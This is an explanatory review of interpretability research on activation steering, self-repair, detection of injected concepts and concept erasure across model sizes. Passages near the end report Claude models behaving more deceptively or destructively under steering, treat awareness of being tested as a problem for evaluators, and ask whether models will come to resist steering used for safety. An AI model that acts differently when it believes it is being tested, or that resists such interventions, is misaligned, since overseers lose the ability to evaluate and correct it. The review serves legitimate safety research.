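A change in behaviour may come from the added vector's length rather than its direction. Researchers can test this by adding other vectors of the same length. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve did this with function vectors for two tasks: translating English into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B, and changing verbs from present to past tense in Qwen2.5-7B. They gave each model prompts whose worked examples had wrong answers. They scored each edit on a scale where 0 means it didn't help and 1 means it helped as much as replacing the last token's activations, in every remaining layer, with those from a prompt with correct examples.

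| Vector added, all of equal length within a model | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector for the task | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Function vector for a different task | −0.03 | 0.67 |
| Difference between correct and incorrect prompts, for the same query | −0.10 | 0.61 |
| The same difference, averaged over other prompts | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| Random direction | −0.32 | 0.18 |

In Llama, only the task's own vector clearly helped. In Qwen, a vector for a different task worked at least as well as the task's own, and even a random direction helped a little. Better performance on the target task therefore doesn't show that Qwen's steering vector was specific to that task.

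The vector used in Llama was 26 times as long as the natural difference between activations on correct and incorrect prompts, and the one used in Qwen was 77 times as long. At their natural length, the vectors had almost no effect. The greater scaling in Qwen could be one reason its response was less specific. The task, layer and steering strength also differed, and Shih and colleagues warn against treating the result as a general difference between Llama and Qwen. Model size can't explain it either, since Llama has 8 billion parameters and Qwen has 7 billion.

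## Large models that recover from steering

A steering vector can also lose its effect because the model undoes the change. Later layers may compensate before the model produces its next token, so that nothing shows in the text, or the model may write something off course and then correct it. In the best comparison available, later layers compensate less in larger models. But a study of five models found written corrections almost only in the largest.

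### Self-repair inside the network

Researchers discovered compensation by removing parts of a model rather than adding vectors. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one attention layer by replacing its output with its output on a different prompt. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so they could calculate the layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer. Ablation usually lowered the logit by much less than this contribution, though one would expect a drop at least as large. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the loss.

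Later layers compensated for the ablation in two ways. A later attention layer contributed more than usual. Some later MLPs (the parts of layers that process each token separately) also lowered the top answer's logit less than they normally do. For example, if an attention layer adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the attention layer also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

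Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect in models of several families and sizes when they ablated single attention heads, the parallel units in an attention layer. The repair was partial on average but varied greatly from token to token, sometimes more than offsetting the ablation. Up to about 30% of it came from the final normalization, which divides the activation by a number proportional to its length before the model computes logits. Removing a head usually shortens the activation, so dividing by the smaller number leaves the rest of the activation slightly larger.

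Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose one in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. In their account, the parts that seem to react to an ablation were opposing the signal all along. In four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the model's signal for whether a statement is true. They then weakened that signal in steps, first to zero and then to its value for the opposite answer. The contributions of 68 of the 81 later directions tested changed roughly in a straight line, whereas a backup that switches on when the signal disappears would have stayed flat and then jumped. Of those 68 directions, 52 worked against the signal.

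If this is right, a part that opposes a signal in proportion to its strength should also oppose a steering vector that strengthens the signal. But the response was linear only within the normal range of activations and levelled off beyond it, so a strong enough steering vector may overcome the opposition. Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2 Small on a different task, picking the right name to complete a sentence, and seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed the same pattern. They did not compare model sizes.

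### Weaker repair in larger Pythia models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, did compare sizes, using six Pythia models and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some attention heads find the right name, "Mary", and raise its logit. The researchers silenced these heads until they had removed a similar contribution in every model, then measured how far Mary's lead over John actually fell. In logits:

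| Parameters | Contribution removed | Actual fall in the lead | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smallest models repaired all the damage and a little more, while the two largest repaired a third of it. Gupta and colleagues traced part of the difference to heads that normally reduce the right name's lead. In the smallest model, these heads reduce the lead by about 25% of its final size, compared with 5% in the largest, so the largest model gains less when they weaken along with the signal. Other heads in the largest model also help, and freezing the most responsive ones lowered the lead by a further 0.30. But the response involves 34 heads, compared with one in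 the 1-billion-parameter model, and some of their changes may cancel out. Repair also shrank with size in Meta's OPT models.

This is evidence against Ali and colleagues' explanation for the decline in Llama 2, which is that steering weakens in larger models because they have more layers in which to undo it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* provides further evidence against it from the same Pythia family, where the average change in probability from steering rose from 0.011 at 160 million parameters to 0.037 at 6.9 billion. Neither result settles the matter for Llama 2, because the Pythia models have had no chat training, the repair experiment covers one narrow task, and findings about removing a signal the model relies on may not apply to adding an unfamiliar one.

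### What happens to an added vector

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) added a steering vector at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B and compared the resulting activations with those of the unsteered model. The part of the difference along the vector shrank exponentially over the following layers, which they interpret as the network recovering from the disturbance.

A vector can fade in this sense and still have an effect, because later layers may convert it into other features. In the same experiments, Hahami and colleagues added the vector to one of five sentences. One layer later, the attention of all 32 heads had shifted most towards that sentence, so information about the disturbance had already spread elsewhere by the time the original direction faded. They tested only one model, so they can't show whether vectors fade faster in larger ones.

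Disturbances to the input grow rather than fade through the layers, and more so in larger models. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) added typos and similar errors to prompts and measured how far the activations moved from those for the clean text. They divided the average divergence in the last third of the layers by that in the first third. The ratio was 1.6 for Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, 2.9 at 7 billion and 4.1 at 14 billion. In Llama it rose from 2.1 at 1 billion to 5.3 at 8 billion.

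Larger models therefore don't recover from every disturbance. But typos affect many features at once, unlike a steering vector, and how far a model's activations diverge is a poor predictor of wrong answers. Under one set of typos, Llama-3-8B's activations diverged about five times as much as those of Phi-3.5, a smaller Microsoft model, yet Llama kept 87 to 90% of its correct answers and Phi kept only 60 to 72%.

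### Llama-3.3-70B starts its answer again

Recovery is easier to see when a model corrects itself in writing. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five chat models 38 everyday questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet, while steering them towards an unrelated topic. They added the direction of a randomly chosen SAE latent to the model's activations at every token it generated. They excluded latents that the question itself activated and those with abstract labels.

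The researchers set the steering strength separately for each latent, searching for the value at which a model's first attempt at an answer scored 30 out of 100 on average, compared with 88 to 92 without steering. Steering therefore lowered first-attempt scores by about the same amount in all five models, which avoids the problem of comparing models at equal raw strength. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored the answers and counted a new attempt only where the model explicitly started over, with words like "let me try again". A response counted as a recovery if its last attempt scored higher than its first.

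In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate probability while the researchers steered it towards body positions. It began by telling the reader to stand with feet together, lean forward and count any tingling. It then wrote that it had made a mistake, and went on to give a proper explanation, which scored 75. The steering was still on during this new answer, which contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

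Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses and recovered in 3.8%. The other models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B, started over in at most 1.2% and recovered in under 1%. Without steering, no model started over in any of 7,892 responses. Four other judge models also ranked Llama-3.3-70B well ahead of the rest. Steering with vectors made from the titles of random Wikipedia articles, instead of SAEs, gave a recovery rate of 3.6% in 278 responses, so the effect doesn't depend on SAEs.

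Recovery was most common slightly below the calibrated strength. Weaker steering left less to correct, and stronger steering made the text too repetitive for the model to get back on topic.

### What starts a correction and what sustains it

McKenzie and colleagues tested whether the model restarts because it reacts to the nonsense it has written, a simpler explanation than that it detects the interference in its own activations. They took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic answers by the steered model, placed them at the start of a new answer, and let the same model continue without steering. It corrected itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases. With steering on, it did so for only 2 to 3% of the same questions. This rate is lower than the overall 7.4% because the test excluded answers with early corrections.

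The text alone can therefore cause a restart. Steering made the model's corrections less likely to help, with about half improving the answer, compared with about 95% without steering.

It is harder to explain how the steered model stays on topic after a correction. Its own recent sentences are now about the right subject, which should help it continue. To measure how much, the researchers compared three kinds of steered text in 447 cases of recovery, using a simpler relevance score:

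| Steered text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Answer with no on-topic text before it | 8.7 |
| Continuation of on-topic text written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its correction | 54.5 |

On-topic text of the same length raised the score by about 22 points, while text after the model's own correction scored about 46 points higher. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent context explains roughly half the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction, which may specify more clearly what to avoid, or from an internal process that counteracts the vector.

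The unexplained half may be smaller than it looks. A case counts as a recovery only if the later attempt was better, so the last row of the table contains only successful corrections, while the middle row includes every continuation, good or bad. It would be fairer to regenerate the text after each correction and score all the results.

### Changing how often the model recovers

McKenzie and colleagues looked for an internal process behind this recovery and found 26 SAE latents that responded differently when answers matched their questions than when the answers were shuffled. Setting all 26 to zero reduced the share of steered responses with more than one attempt from 7.4% to 5.5%, and the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. First attempts were about as good as before. Removing random latents that were active equally often and equally strongly didn't reduce recovery.

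With nearly 5,000 responses in each condition, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. A check on 20 new questions provides much weaker evidence, because its fall from 5.0% to 3.8% is a difference of about three responses out of 240. Eight of the 26 latents were more active when the answer was on topic, and removing only those eight also reduced recovery, so the latents don't simply detect off-topic text. Three-quarters of the repeated attempts remained after all 26 were removed, so most of the behaviour must have other causes.

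A prompt had a far larger effect. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised the share of responses with repeated attempts from 7.4% to 31.7%, and recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. About half of the attempts succeeded with or without the prompt, so the extra recoveries came from the model trying more often. McKenzie and colleagues report in a summary of the work that the same prompt raised recoveries in Llama-3.1-8B from 0.4% to 2.2%.

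Training had a similar result. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on invented answers that wandered off topic and then recovered, teaching it only the recovery part. The model then started over more often, but the share of attempts that improved the answer stayed the same. The researchers did not steer the model during training, though doing so might have taught it to resist steering better.

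### Whether size explains the recovery

Recovery does not increase gradually with size across the five models. Gemma-2-27B is more than ten times as large as Gemma-2-2B, and both recovered in under 1% of responses. Only Llama 3.3 stands out, and it differs from the other models in more than size, since it was released later than Llama 3.1 and trained differently.

McKenzie and colleagues also steered the models at different relative depths, 0.41 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.48 to 0.62 for the others. They steered the largest model at layer 33, although its SAE came from layer 50, partly because the earlier layer gave clearer recoveries. Steering earlier leaves the model more layers in which to respond. The SAEs also came from different developers, and those for Gemma were trained on base models rather than the chat models used in the experiment.

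The measure counts only corrections that the model states, so a small model that returned to the question without comment would score zero. The researchers tried a second judge that also looked for silent recoveries, but dropped it because it flagged recoveries that a human rater didn't see. Small models could therefore be making silent recoveries that the measure misses.

Restarts are also too rare to explain why steering had less effect on average in some large models. If 3.8% of responses improve by 50 points out of 100, the average rises by only about 2 points. Restarts also can't explain the decline in Llama 2, because that experiment used multiple-choice answers.

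### Can models detect an injected concept?

A model might resist steering better if it could detect the steering vector before producing any strange text. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added vectors for particular concepts to the activations of Claude models and asked whether they detected an injected thought. The models sometimes said yes and named the concept. *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes this detection as unreliable, and reports that training can make much smaller models detect steering reliably.

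A "yes" is hard to interpret, because the vector may just make "yes" more likely. Hahami and colleagues found this in Llama-3.1-8B. After allowing for its normal preference for "no", the model seemed to detect strong injections at the first layer 97% of the time. But the same vectors also pushed it towards "yes" when it was asked whether humans can breathe underwater, and the two shifts were almost identical across 40 combinations of layer and strength. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same problem in this model, but notes that it may not arise in larger ones. Lindsey ran control questions of this kind on Claude.

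Hahami and colleagues then asked questions that Llama couldn't answer correctly just by being more inclined to say "yes". When they injected a vector into one of ten sentences, Llama picked the right sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It also identified which of two sentences had received the stronger injection with up to 83% accuracy. Both abilities appeared only when the injection was in the first few layers, and vanished for injections in the second half of the network. An 8-billion-parameter model can therefore use some information about a disturbance in its early layers.

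*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that open-weight models detected injected vectors at moderate rates and never reported one when none had been injected. That alone wouldn't rule out the possibility that an injected vector makes a model answer "yes" to any question, but the paper also gives evidence against that explanation. Base models lacked the ability to detect vectors, and it appeared after further training. Together with the success of fine-tuning small models, this suggests that training matters at least as much as size. None of these experiments shows that a model which detects a vector is harder to steer. McKenzie and colleagues' test suggests that it isn't, since their model corrected itself most often when there was no vector to detect.

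### Steering in Anthropic's large models

Reports from AI companies are the only evidence about steering in models near the frontier, and they are sparse. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes using steering to suppress the model's internal representations of being tested. If the model behaves well only because it recognizes a test, suppressing these representations should make it behave worse, and its behaviour did get slightly worse. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of part of the card, describes six steering conditions, of which the one that used a vector related to monitoring led to the most misaligned behaviour.

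The company's later system card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports the same experiment with the same three vectors. Suppressing awareness of testing increased deception and important omissions slightly more than in earlier models, though the effect was still modest. That is not what one would expect if newer models were becoming more resistant to steering. The effect may be modest because the model partly resisted the vector, or because recognizing a test has little influence on its behavior.

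Emotion vectors had a clearer effect in Mythos Preview. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, another summary of the card, steering towards positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and steering towards negative ones made them rarer. Vectors can still change what a very capable model does, but these results don't include a comparison with smaller models at matched strength, so they can't show whether larger models are harder to steer.

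### Will single-vector steering soon fail?

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* predicts that steering will stop working. The post argues that a weak vector lets the model recover, while a strong one damages its abilities. If models get better at recovering, the range of strengths between the two will shrink to nothing. In the post's test on Gemma 3, this range was narrower in larger models. The post also cites Llama-3.3-70B's restarts and compares them with models' awareness of being tested, which went from the first signs in Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to a serious problem for evaluators of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It suggests that resistance to steering might grow as fast.

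The evidence on recovery gives this only limited support. One commenter on the post thinks models resist steering because of self-repair, which the commenter links to dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training). But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, and larger Pythia models show weaker self-repair. Restarts are more common in the largest model McKenzie and colleagues tested, but that model still failed to recover in 96% of responses.

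Restarts may also matter least for the kinds of steering that safety researchers most want to use, such as making a model more honest or less inclined to think it is being tested. Restarts happen when a model reads text that is plainly off topic, such as advice on posture in an answer about probability. Steering towards honesty or away from suspicion of a test leaves the answer on topic, so the model has nothing obvious to correct. McKenzie and colleagues did not test steering towards honesty, awareness of tests or harmful content, and they left out abstract latents partly because models struggle to recognize that kind of steering as abnormal.

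The prediction could still come true for models trained to reason at length. These models often stop and correct themselves in ordinary use, which Llama-3.3-70B never did on these questions without steering. If models recover because they read their own mistakes, more practice at checking their work should make recovery more common in models of any size.

Other commenters on the post expect better steering methods to keep pace. The author replies that this would make safety depend on finding a new method each time the old one fails. The results from Claude show that steering vectors still work on at least some behaviours in very capable models, so a general failure of steering doesn't look imminent. The narrower worry about overriding facts that a model knows well has more support, but that support comes from the small Gemma 3 experiment, not from evidence that larger models recover better.

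## Removing a concept from small and large models

The main questions about concept erasure in larger models are whether it really removes the information and what else it removes. The clearest comparison within model families covers only one concept, part of speech. Removing it did more damage to larger LLaMA models but showed no steady trend with size in Pythia, and a second erasure method produced the opposite pattern. In principle, removing one well-chosen direction is enough to hide a yes-or-no concept from linear probes in a model of any size, but hiding it from nonlinear classifiers is much harder.

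### Why deleting a probe's direction can fail

A probe's direction works well for reading a concept, but it usually isn't the direction in which the concept shifts the activations. The two directions differ when features are correlated. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) contains a small example with two-dimensional activations. Suppose the first entry is 1 for a formal text and −1 for an informal one. The second entry is the first entry plus 1 if the sentiment is positive, and the first entry minus 1 if it is negative. A formal positive text is then (1, 2), a formal negative one (1, 0), an informal positive one (−1, 0) and an informal negative one (−1, −2).

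The best probe for sentiment subtracts the first entry from the second, which cancels formality and classifies all four texts correctly. Projecting out its direction, (−1, 1), moves the texts to (1.5, 1.5), (0.5, 0.5), (−0.5, −0.5) and (−1.5, −1.5). The positive texts now average (0.5, 0.5) and the negative ones (−0.5, −0.5), so a new probe along the remaining line still has an AUROC of 0.75. Sentiment is still detectable because it shifts activations along the second entry, and projecting out the probe's direction removes only part of that shift.

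Real probes are trained on limited data, so the directions they find are slightly wrong. This error also inflated the count of deception directions in larger models.

### Projecting again and again

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) repeats the removal step to catch information about the concept that earlier rounds left behind. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) fit a linear classifier and project every activation onto its nullspace, the set of vectors that its weights score as zero. They then fit a new classifier to the projected activations and repeat the process until no classifier beats guessing the most common label. For a yes-or-no concept, each round removes one dimension.

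One test of INLP used word vectors for the 7,500 words most associated with men, the 7,500 most associated with women and 7,500 neutral words. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy in telling the two genders apart had fallen from 100% to 49.3%.

Repeating the projection can also remove information unrelated to the concept. In the sentiment example, the first round leaves all four texts on a single line. The second round projects out that line and puts every text at (0, 0), erasing formality as well as sentiment.

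Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that removing a concept can destroy other features even under very favourable conditions. They assumed that a concept has its own entries in the activation and that these entries alone separate the labels perfectly. A probe trained to keep the two classes as far apart as possible will still put weight on other features if they help with the examples nearest the boundary. Projecting out the probe's direction then mixes the concept with those features. Later rounds of training and projection can't undo the mixing, and enough of them leave nothing useful in the activation. In their experiments, the more strongly a classifier's main task was correlated with the concept, the more INLP damaged its performance on that task, until it was guessing at random.

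Most rounds of INLP may also be unnecessary. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues projected out only the difference between the average vectors of the two gender groups. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and words kept more of their original neighbours.

### One edit that makes the averages equal

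LEACE rests on a proof by Belrose and colleagues that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. A linear probe's average score over a class equals its score at the class's average activation. If the classes share one average, the probe therefore gives each of them the same average score. Under a convex loss, such as that of logistic regression, variation around that score cannot lower the loss, so a probe that ignores its input does at least as well. If the averages differ, a probe with a small weight along the difference has a lower logistic regression loss than a constant guess.

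The guarantee applies to loss, not accuracy. In the earlier toy model of four reviews, the positive and negative groups have the same average after erasure, but a well-placed cut-off still classifies three of the four reviews correctly.

Many edits make the averages equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least. For a concept with two values, its formula reduces to

h − (p·(h − m))δ

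where m is the average activation, δ is the difference between the two class averages, and p is a probe direction that takes correlations between entries into account:

p = Σ⁻¹δ / (δ·Σ⁻¹δ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together. LEACE therefore measures the concept along one direction, p, and subtracts along another, δ, whereas an ordinary projection uses the same direction for both.

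In the sentiment example, m is (0, 0), δ is (0, 2) and p is (−0.5, 0.5). For the formal positive text, p·h is 0.5, so LEACE subtracts (0, 1) and leaves (1, 1). The three possible edits compare as follows:

| Text | Original | Probe direction projected out | Mean difference projected out | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, positive | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Formal, negative | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
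| Informal, positive | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Informal, negative | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Mean squared change | – | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Can a linear probe read sentiment? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Projecting out the mean difference hides sentiment but also sets the second entry to zero, so a later layer can no longer read formality from it. LEACE keeps the part of the second entry that is predictable from the first. It hides sentiment just as well with half the mean squared change, and Belrose and colleagues proved that no other combination of a matrix and a constant shift can hide it with a smaller mean squared change.

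LEACE also removes few dimensions, at most k − 1 for a concept with k labels, because there are at most k − 1 independent differences between the class averages. For 18 parts of speech in BERT, it removed 17 of the model's 768 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a linear classifier could still predict part of speech better than chance. When Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, a linear probe for gender fell to chance, while accuracy in predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

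The class averages are exactly equal only on the data used to fit the edit, and they will differ slightly on new text. A wider model needs more data to keep this difference small, because Σ has one entry for each pair of dimensions, or about 34 million distinct entries at a width of 8,192.

### Removing part of speech from seven models

Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE at every layer of a model, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit and apply the edit for the first layer, run the edited activations through that layer, and then fit the edit for the next one.

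Fitting all the edits at once on the unedited model would be simpler, but an edit at one layer changes the activations at every later one, so the later edits may no longer remove the concept. Suppose that in the unedited model the two classes differ by (2, 2) at layer 2, of which (0, 2) comes from layer 1 and layer 2's own input processing adds (2, 0). An edit fitted to these activations subtracts multiples of (2, 2). Once the edit at layer 1 removes the (0, 2), the classes differ at layer 2 by only (2, 0), which no multiple of (2, 2) cancels. The concept stays readable even though each edit was correct for the activations it was fitted to.

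They scrubbed part of speech from three LLaMA models and four Pythia models, using about 4 million tokens to fit the edits and another 4 million to test them. They measured bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions as they had for part of speech. They also tried SAL, an older method that projects out the differences between class averages without adjusting for correlations, like the method in the fourth column of the sentiment table.

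| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 |
| LLaMA, 30 billion | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

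Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions in every model, so all of them rely heavily on that information. In LLaMA, the damage from LEACE grew with size, from 1.04 bits per byte at 7 billion parameters to 1.34 at 30 billion. In Pythia, it fell from 1.89 to 1.55, rose to 2.93, then fell to 2.58 as the models got larger.

The SAL results suggest the opposite. The damage SAL caused was nearly constant across LLaMA models, at 2.54 to 2.60, but rose steadily with size in Pythia, from 2.63 to 4.07. As with steering, the trend with size depends on the method. Three models would also fall into increasing order by chance one time in six, so the LLaMA trend is weak evidence of a size effect even within LLaMA.

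Some of the Pythia scores are too high to show much about how the models use grammar. A predictor that uses only token frequencies scores 2.66 on the Pythia text and 2.90 on the LLaMA text. After LEACE, three of the four Pythia models do worse than that. These models have lost much more than part-of-speech information, so the difference between 3.57 and 3.20 may reflect how they broke down rather than how much they used grammar. All three LLaMA models stay below the baseline, which makes their results easier to interpret.

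In early runs, LEACE made activations at certain layers of some models grow without limit. Belrose and colleagues solved this by blending LEACE with SAL wherever LEACE would increase the total variance. The edit may therefore be less precise in some models than in others, which could also affect the comparison.

LEACE equalizes the class averages in every model, so the table measures how much erasure worsens a model's predictions, not whether the erasure succeeds. Even a firm trend would therefore not show that erasure becomes less reliable with size. A larger LLaMA model's predictions may worsen more because it makes better use of grammar, or because it has more layers and the edits distort other features at each one. Part of speech is also an unusual concept because it affects the prediction of almost every word. Removing something narrower, such as a person's gender, might do little harm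 at any size. Belrose and colleagues call for tests on much narrower concepts.

The random control does show a small benefit of size. Removing random directions raised the loss by 0.09 bits per byte in the smallest Pythia model and by only 0.01 in the largest. We would expect this if about the same number of directions was removed from each model, because 17 directions are 2.2% of the smallest model's width and 0.3% of the largest's.

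### Do larger models need more directions removed?

A linear probe can't detect a yes-or-no concept once the average activations for "yes" and "no" examples are equal. Those two averages differ along a single direction, so removing one direction is enough in a model of any size. Methods that seem to need more directions in larger models remove poorly chosen ones.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, provide a good illustration. They tried to erase the difference between correct and incorrect answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. One method, RLACE, searches for the projection that leaves a competing probe worst off. The other was INLP with 32 rounds. AUROC before and after:

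| Model | Before | RLACE, one direction | INLP, 32 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 Large, 774 million | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2, 7 billion | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

RLACE reached chance with one direction in all five models, whereas the INLP results alone would suggest that the larger models spread correctness over many more directions. INLP left about a third of the original advantage over chance in the GPT-2 models and more than half in the others, so the larger models' higher starting point doesn't fully explain the gap in INLP's results.

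INLP may do so poorly partly because the directions it removes are noisy. GPT-2's first probe had an AUROC of 1.00 on its training examples, but probes on this model usually reach only 0.77 on new examples, so much of the fitted direction must be noise. Removing it lowered the training AUROC only to 0.94. Thirty-two such directions are 4% of GPT-2's width but less than 1% of Mistral's, so a wide model has many more directions left that could yield a usable probe. Training may also matter, because the two GPT-2 models are base models and the other three are instruction-tuned.

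Differences in width also complicate comparisons between models when the same number of directions is removed from each. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) reports its main results with 50 directions removed from each of BERT, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. That is 6.5% of BERT's dimensions but only 1.2% of Llama's, so the same setting is a much stronger intervention in BERT.

### What nonlinear classifiers can still read

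Two groups of activations can have the same average and still differ in other ways, which is why a nonlinear rule could sort the four erased reviews in the toy model. Ravfogel and colleagues found the same in their word vectors. After INLP had reduced linear classifiers to chance accuracy, a small neural network still identified gender with 85.0% accuracy.

The gap can be much larger after LEACE, which changes less. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, trained small neural networks to recover a concept from three kinds of data:

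| Data and concept | Before LEACE | After LEACE | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, gender | 99.4% | 98.6% | 53.5% |
| Word vectors, gender | 100% | 96.3% | 50% |
| Tweets, African-American or Standard American English | 88.0% | 84.5% | 50% |

After LEACE, these classifiers could still detect the concept almost as well as before. Wu and Wei found that concepts are easier to read with linear probes in larger models, but a linear edit doesn't necessarily remove more of the concept from those models. A nonlinear classifier may do no better than a linear one before the edit but much better afterwards.

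Saillenfest and Lemberger's own method tries to match the whole distribution of activations in the two groups, not only the averages. It searches for a projection under which a statistical test, the maximum mean discrepancy, finds as little difference as possible between the groups. The user decides how many dimensions to keep. The best version applies LEACE first. On the biographies, represented by 768 numbers each, it gave these results:

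| Dimensions kept | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (no erasure) | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 500 | 79.7% | 75.5% |
| 250 | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |

Preventing a neural network from recovering gender therefore meant discarding most of the representation, including much of the information about people's jobs. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, because gender and profession are correlated in the data. But BERT, a small and old model, encoded all of these biographies, and a better model might represent gender and profession more separately.

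Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested this on the same biographies. Their method, Obliviator, trains a series of small networks, each of which makes the representation slightly less statistically dependent on gender while preserving other information. *MANCE* (2026), which proposes a rival method, treats Obliviator as the state of the art. At a given level of gender accuracy, profession accuracy was about the same for GPT-2 as for BERT, but clearly higher for Llama-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-7B. When Obliviator could use the profession labels during erasure, DeepSeek's profession accuracy had fallen only slightly by the time gender accuracy reached chance.

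Akbari and colleagues conclude that more capable models separate gender from profession better, so erasing gender loses less information about profession. This is the most encouraging result for erasure in larger models, but size may not be the reason. The four models come from four families, and the two better ones are also newer and trained as assistants. Without the profession labels, DeepSeek improved on BERT by about as much as Llama did, despite having about seven times as many parameters as Llama. The researchers also erased gender only from finished representations of a text. They did not feed the edited activations back into the model to test whether it could still write.

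No nonlinear erasure method has a guarantee like LEACE's. Akbari and colleagues test against several kinds of classifier and report the result of the most successful one, but a different classifier might do better. Belrose and colleagues suspect that a general solution can't be achieved, because in the worst case a representation could hold a concept in encrypted form, where an eraser couldn't find it to remove it.

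### Concepts that come back in later layers

Transformer layers are nonlinear, so they can use the nonlinear information that a linear edit leaves behind. If negative texts cluster near the centre and positive ones lie further out, a single layer can compute the distance from the centre and write it to the residual stream as a new direction. A linear probe one layer later can then separate positive from negative texts again. This differs from self-repair, though the two could look alike to an observer.

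Even without the nonlinear traces, a model can often recover the concept from information that the edit was not meant to remove. For example, "dog" is usually a noun, so a model can recover its part of speech at any layer that still encodes the word.

One of Belrose and colleagues' experiments may show a model rebuilding a concept after it is erased. They erased part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time. The edit had only a mild effect on BERT's predictions until layer 8, and its effect was greatest at layer 11 of 12. They take this to mean that BERT uses part of speech mainly at layer 11. But the same pattern would appear if BERT used it throughout and rebuilt it after each early edit, since an edit at layer 11 leaves almost no layers in which to rebuild it. Fitting a probe a few layers after each edit would distinguish the two explanations.

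Scrubbing every layer limits the problem, because each edit removes whatever the previous layer rebuilt in linear form. A layer can still rebuild the concept and use it within its own computation. Larger models usually have more layers, and so more opportunities to rebuild the concept after an edit at a single layer, but the scrubbing experiments did not measure how much of the concept any of the seven models recovered.

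## Moving an intervention from one model size to another

A team that has built a probe or steering vector for a small model can try to reuse three parts of its work on a larger one. The recipe, meaning the examples and the method that turns them into a vector, usually produces a working vector in the larger model. The settings, such as the layer, the steering strength and the probe's threshold, often fail. The vector itself can work in a model more than 100 times as large, but only after researchers fit a map between the two models' activations.

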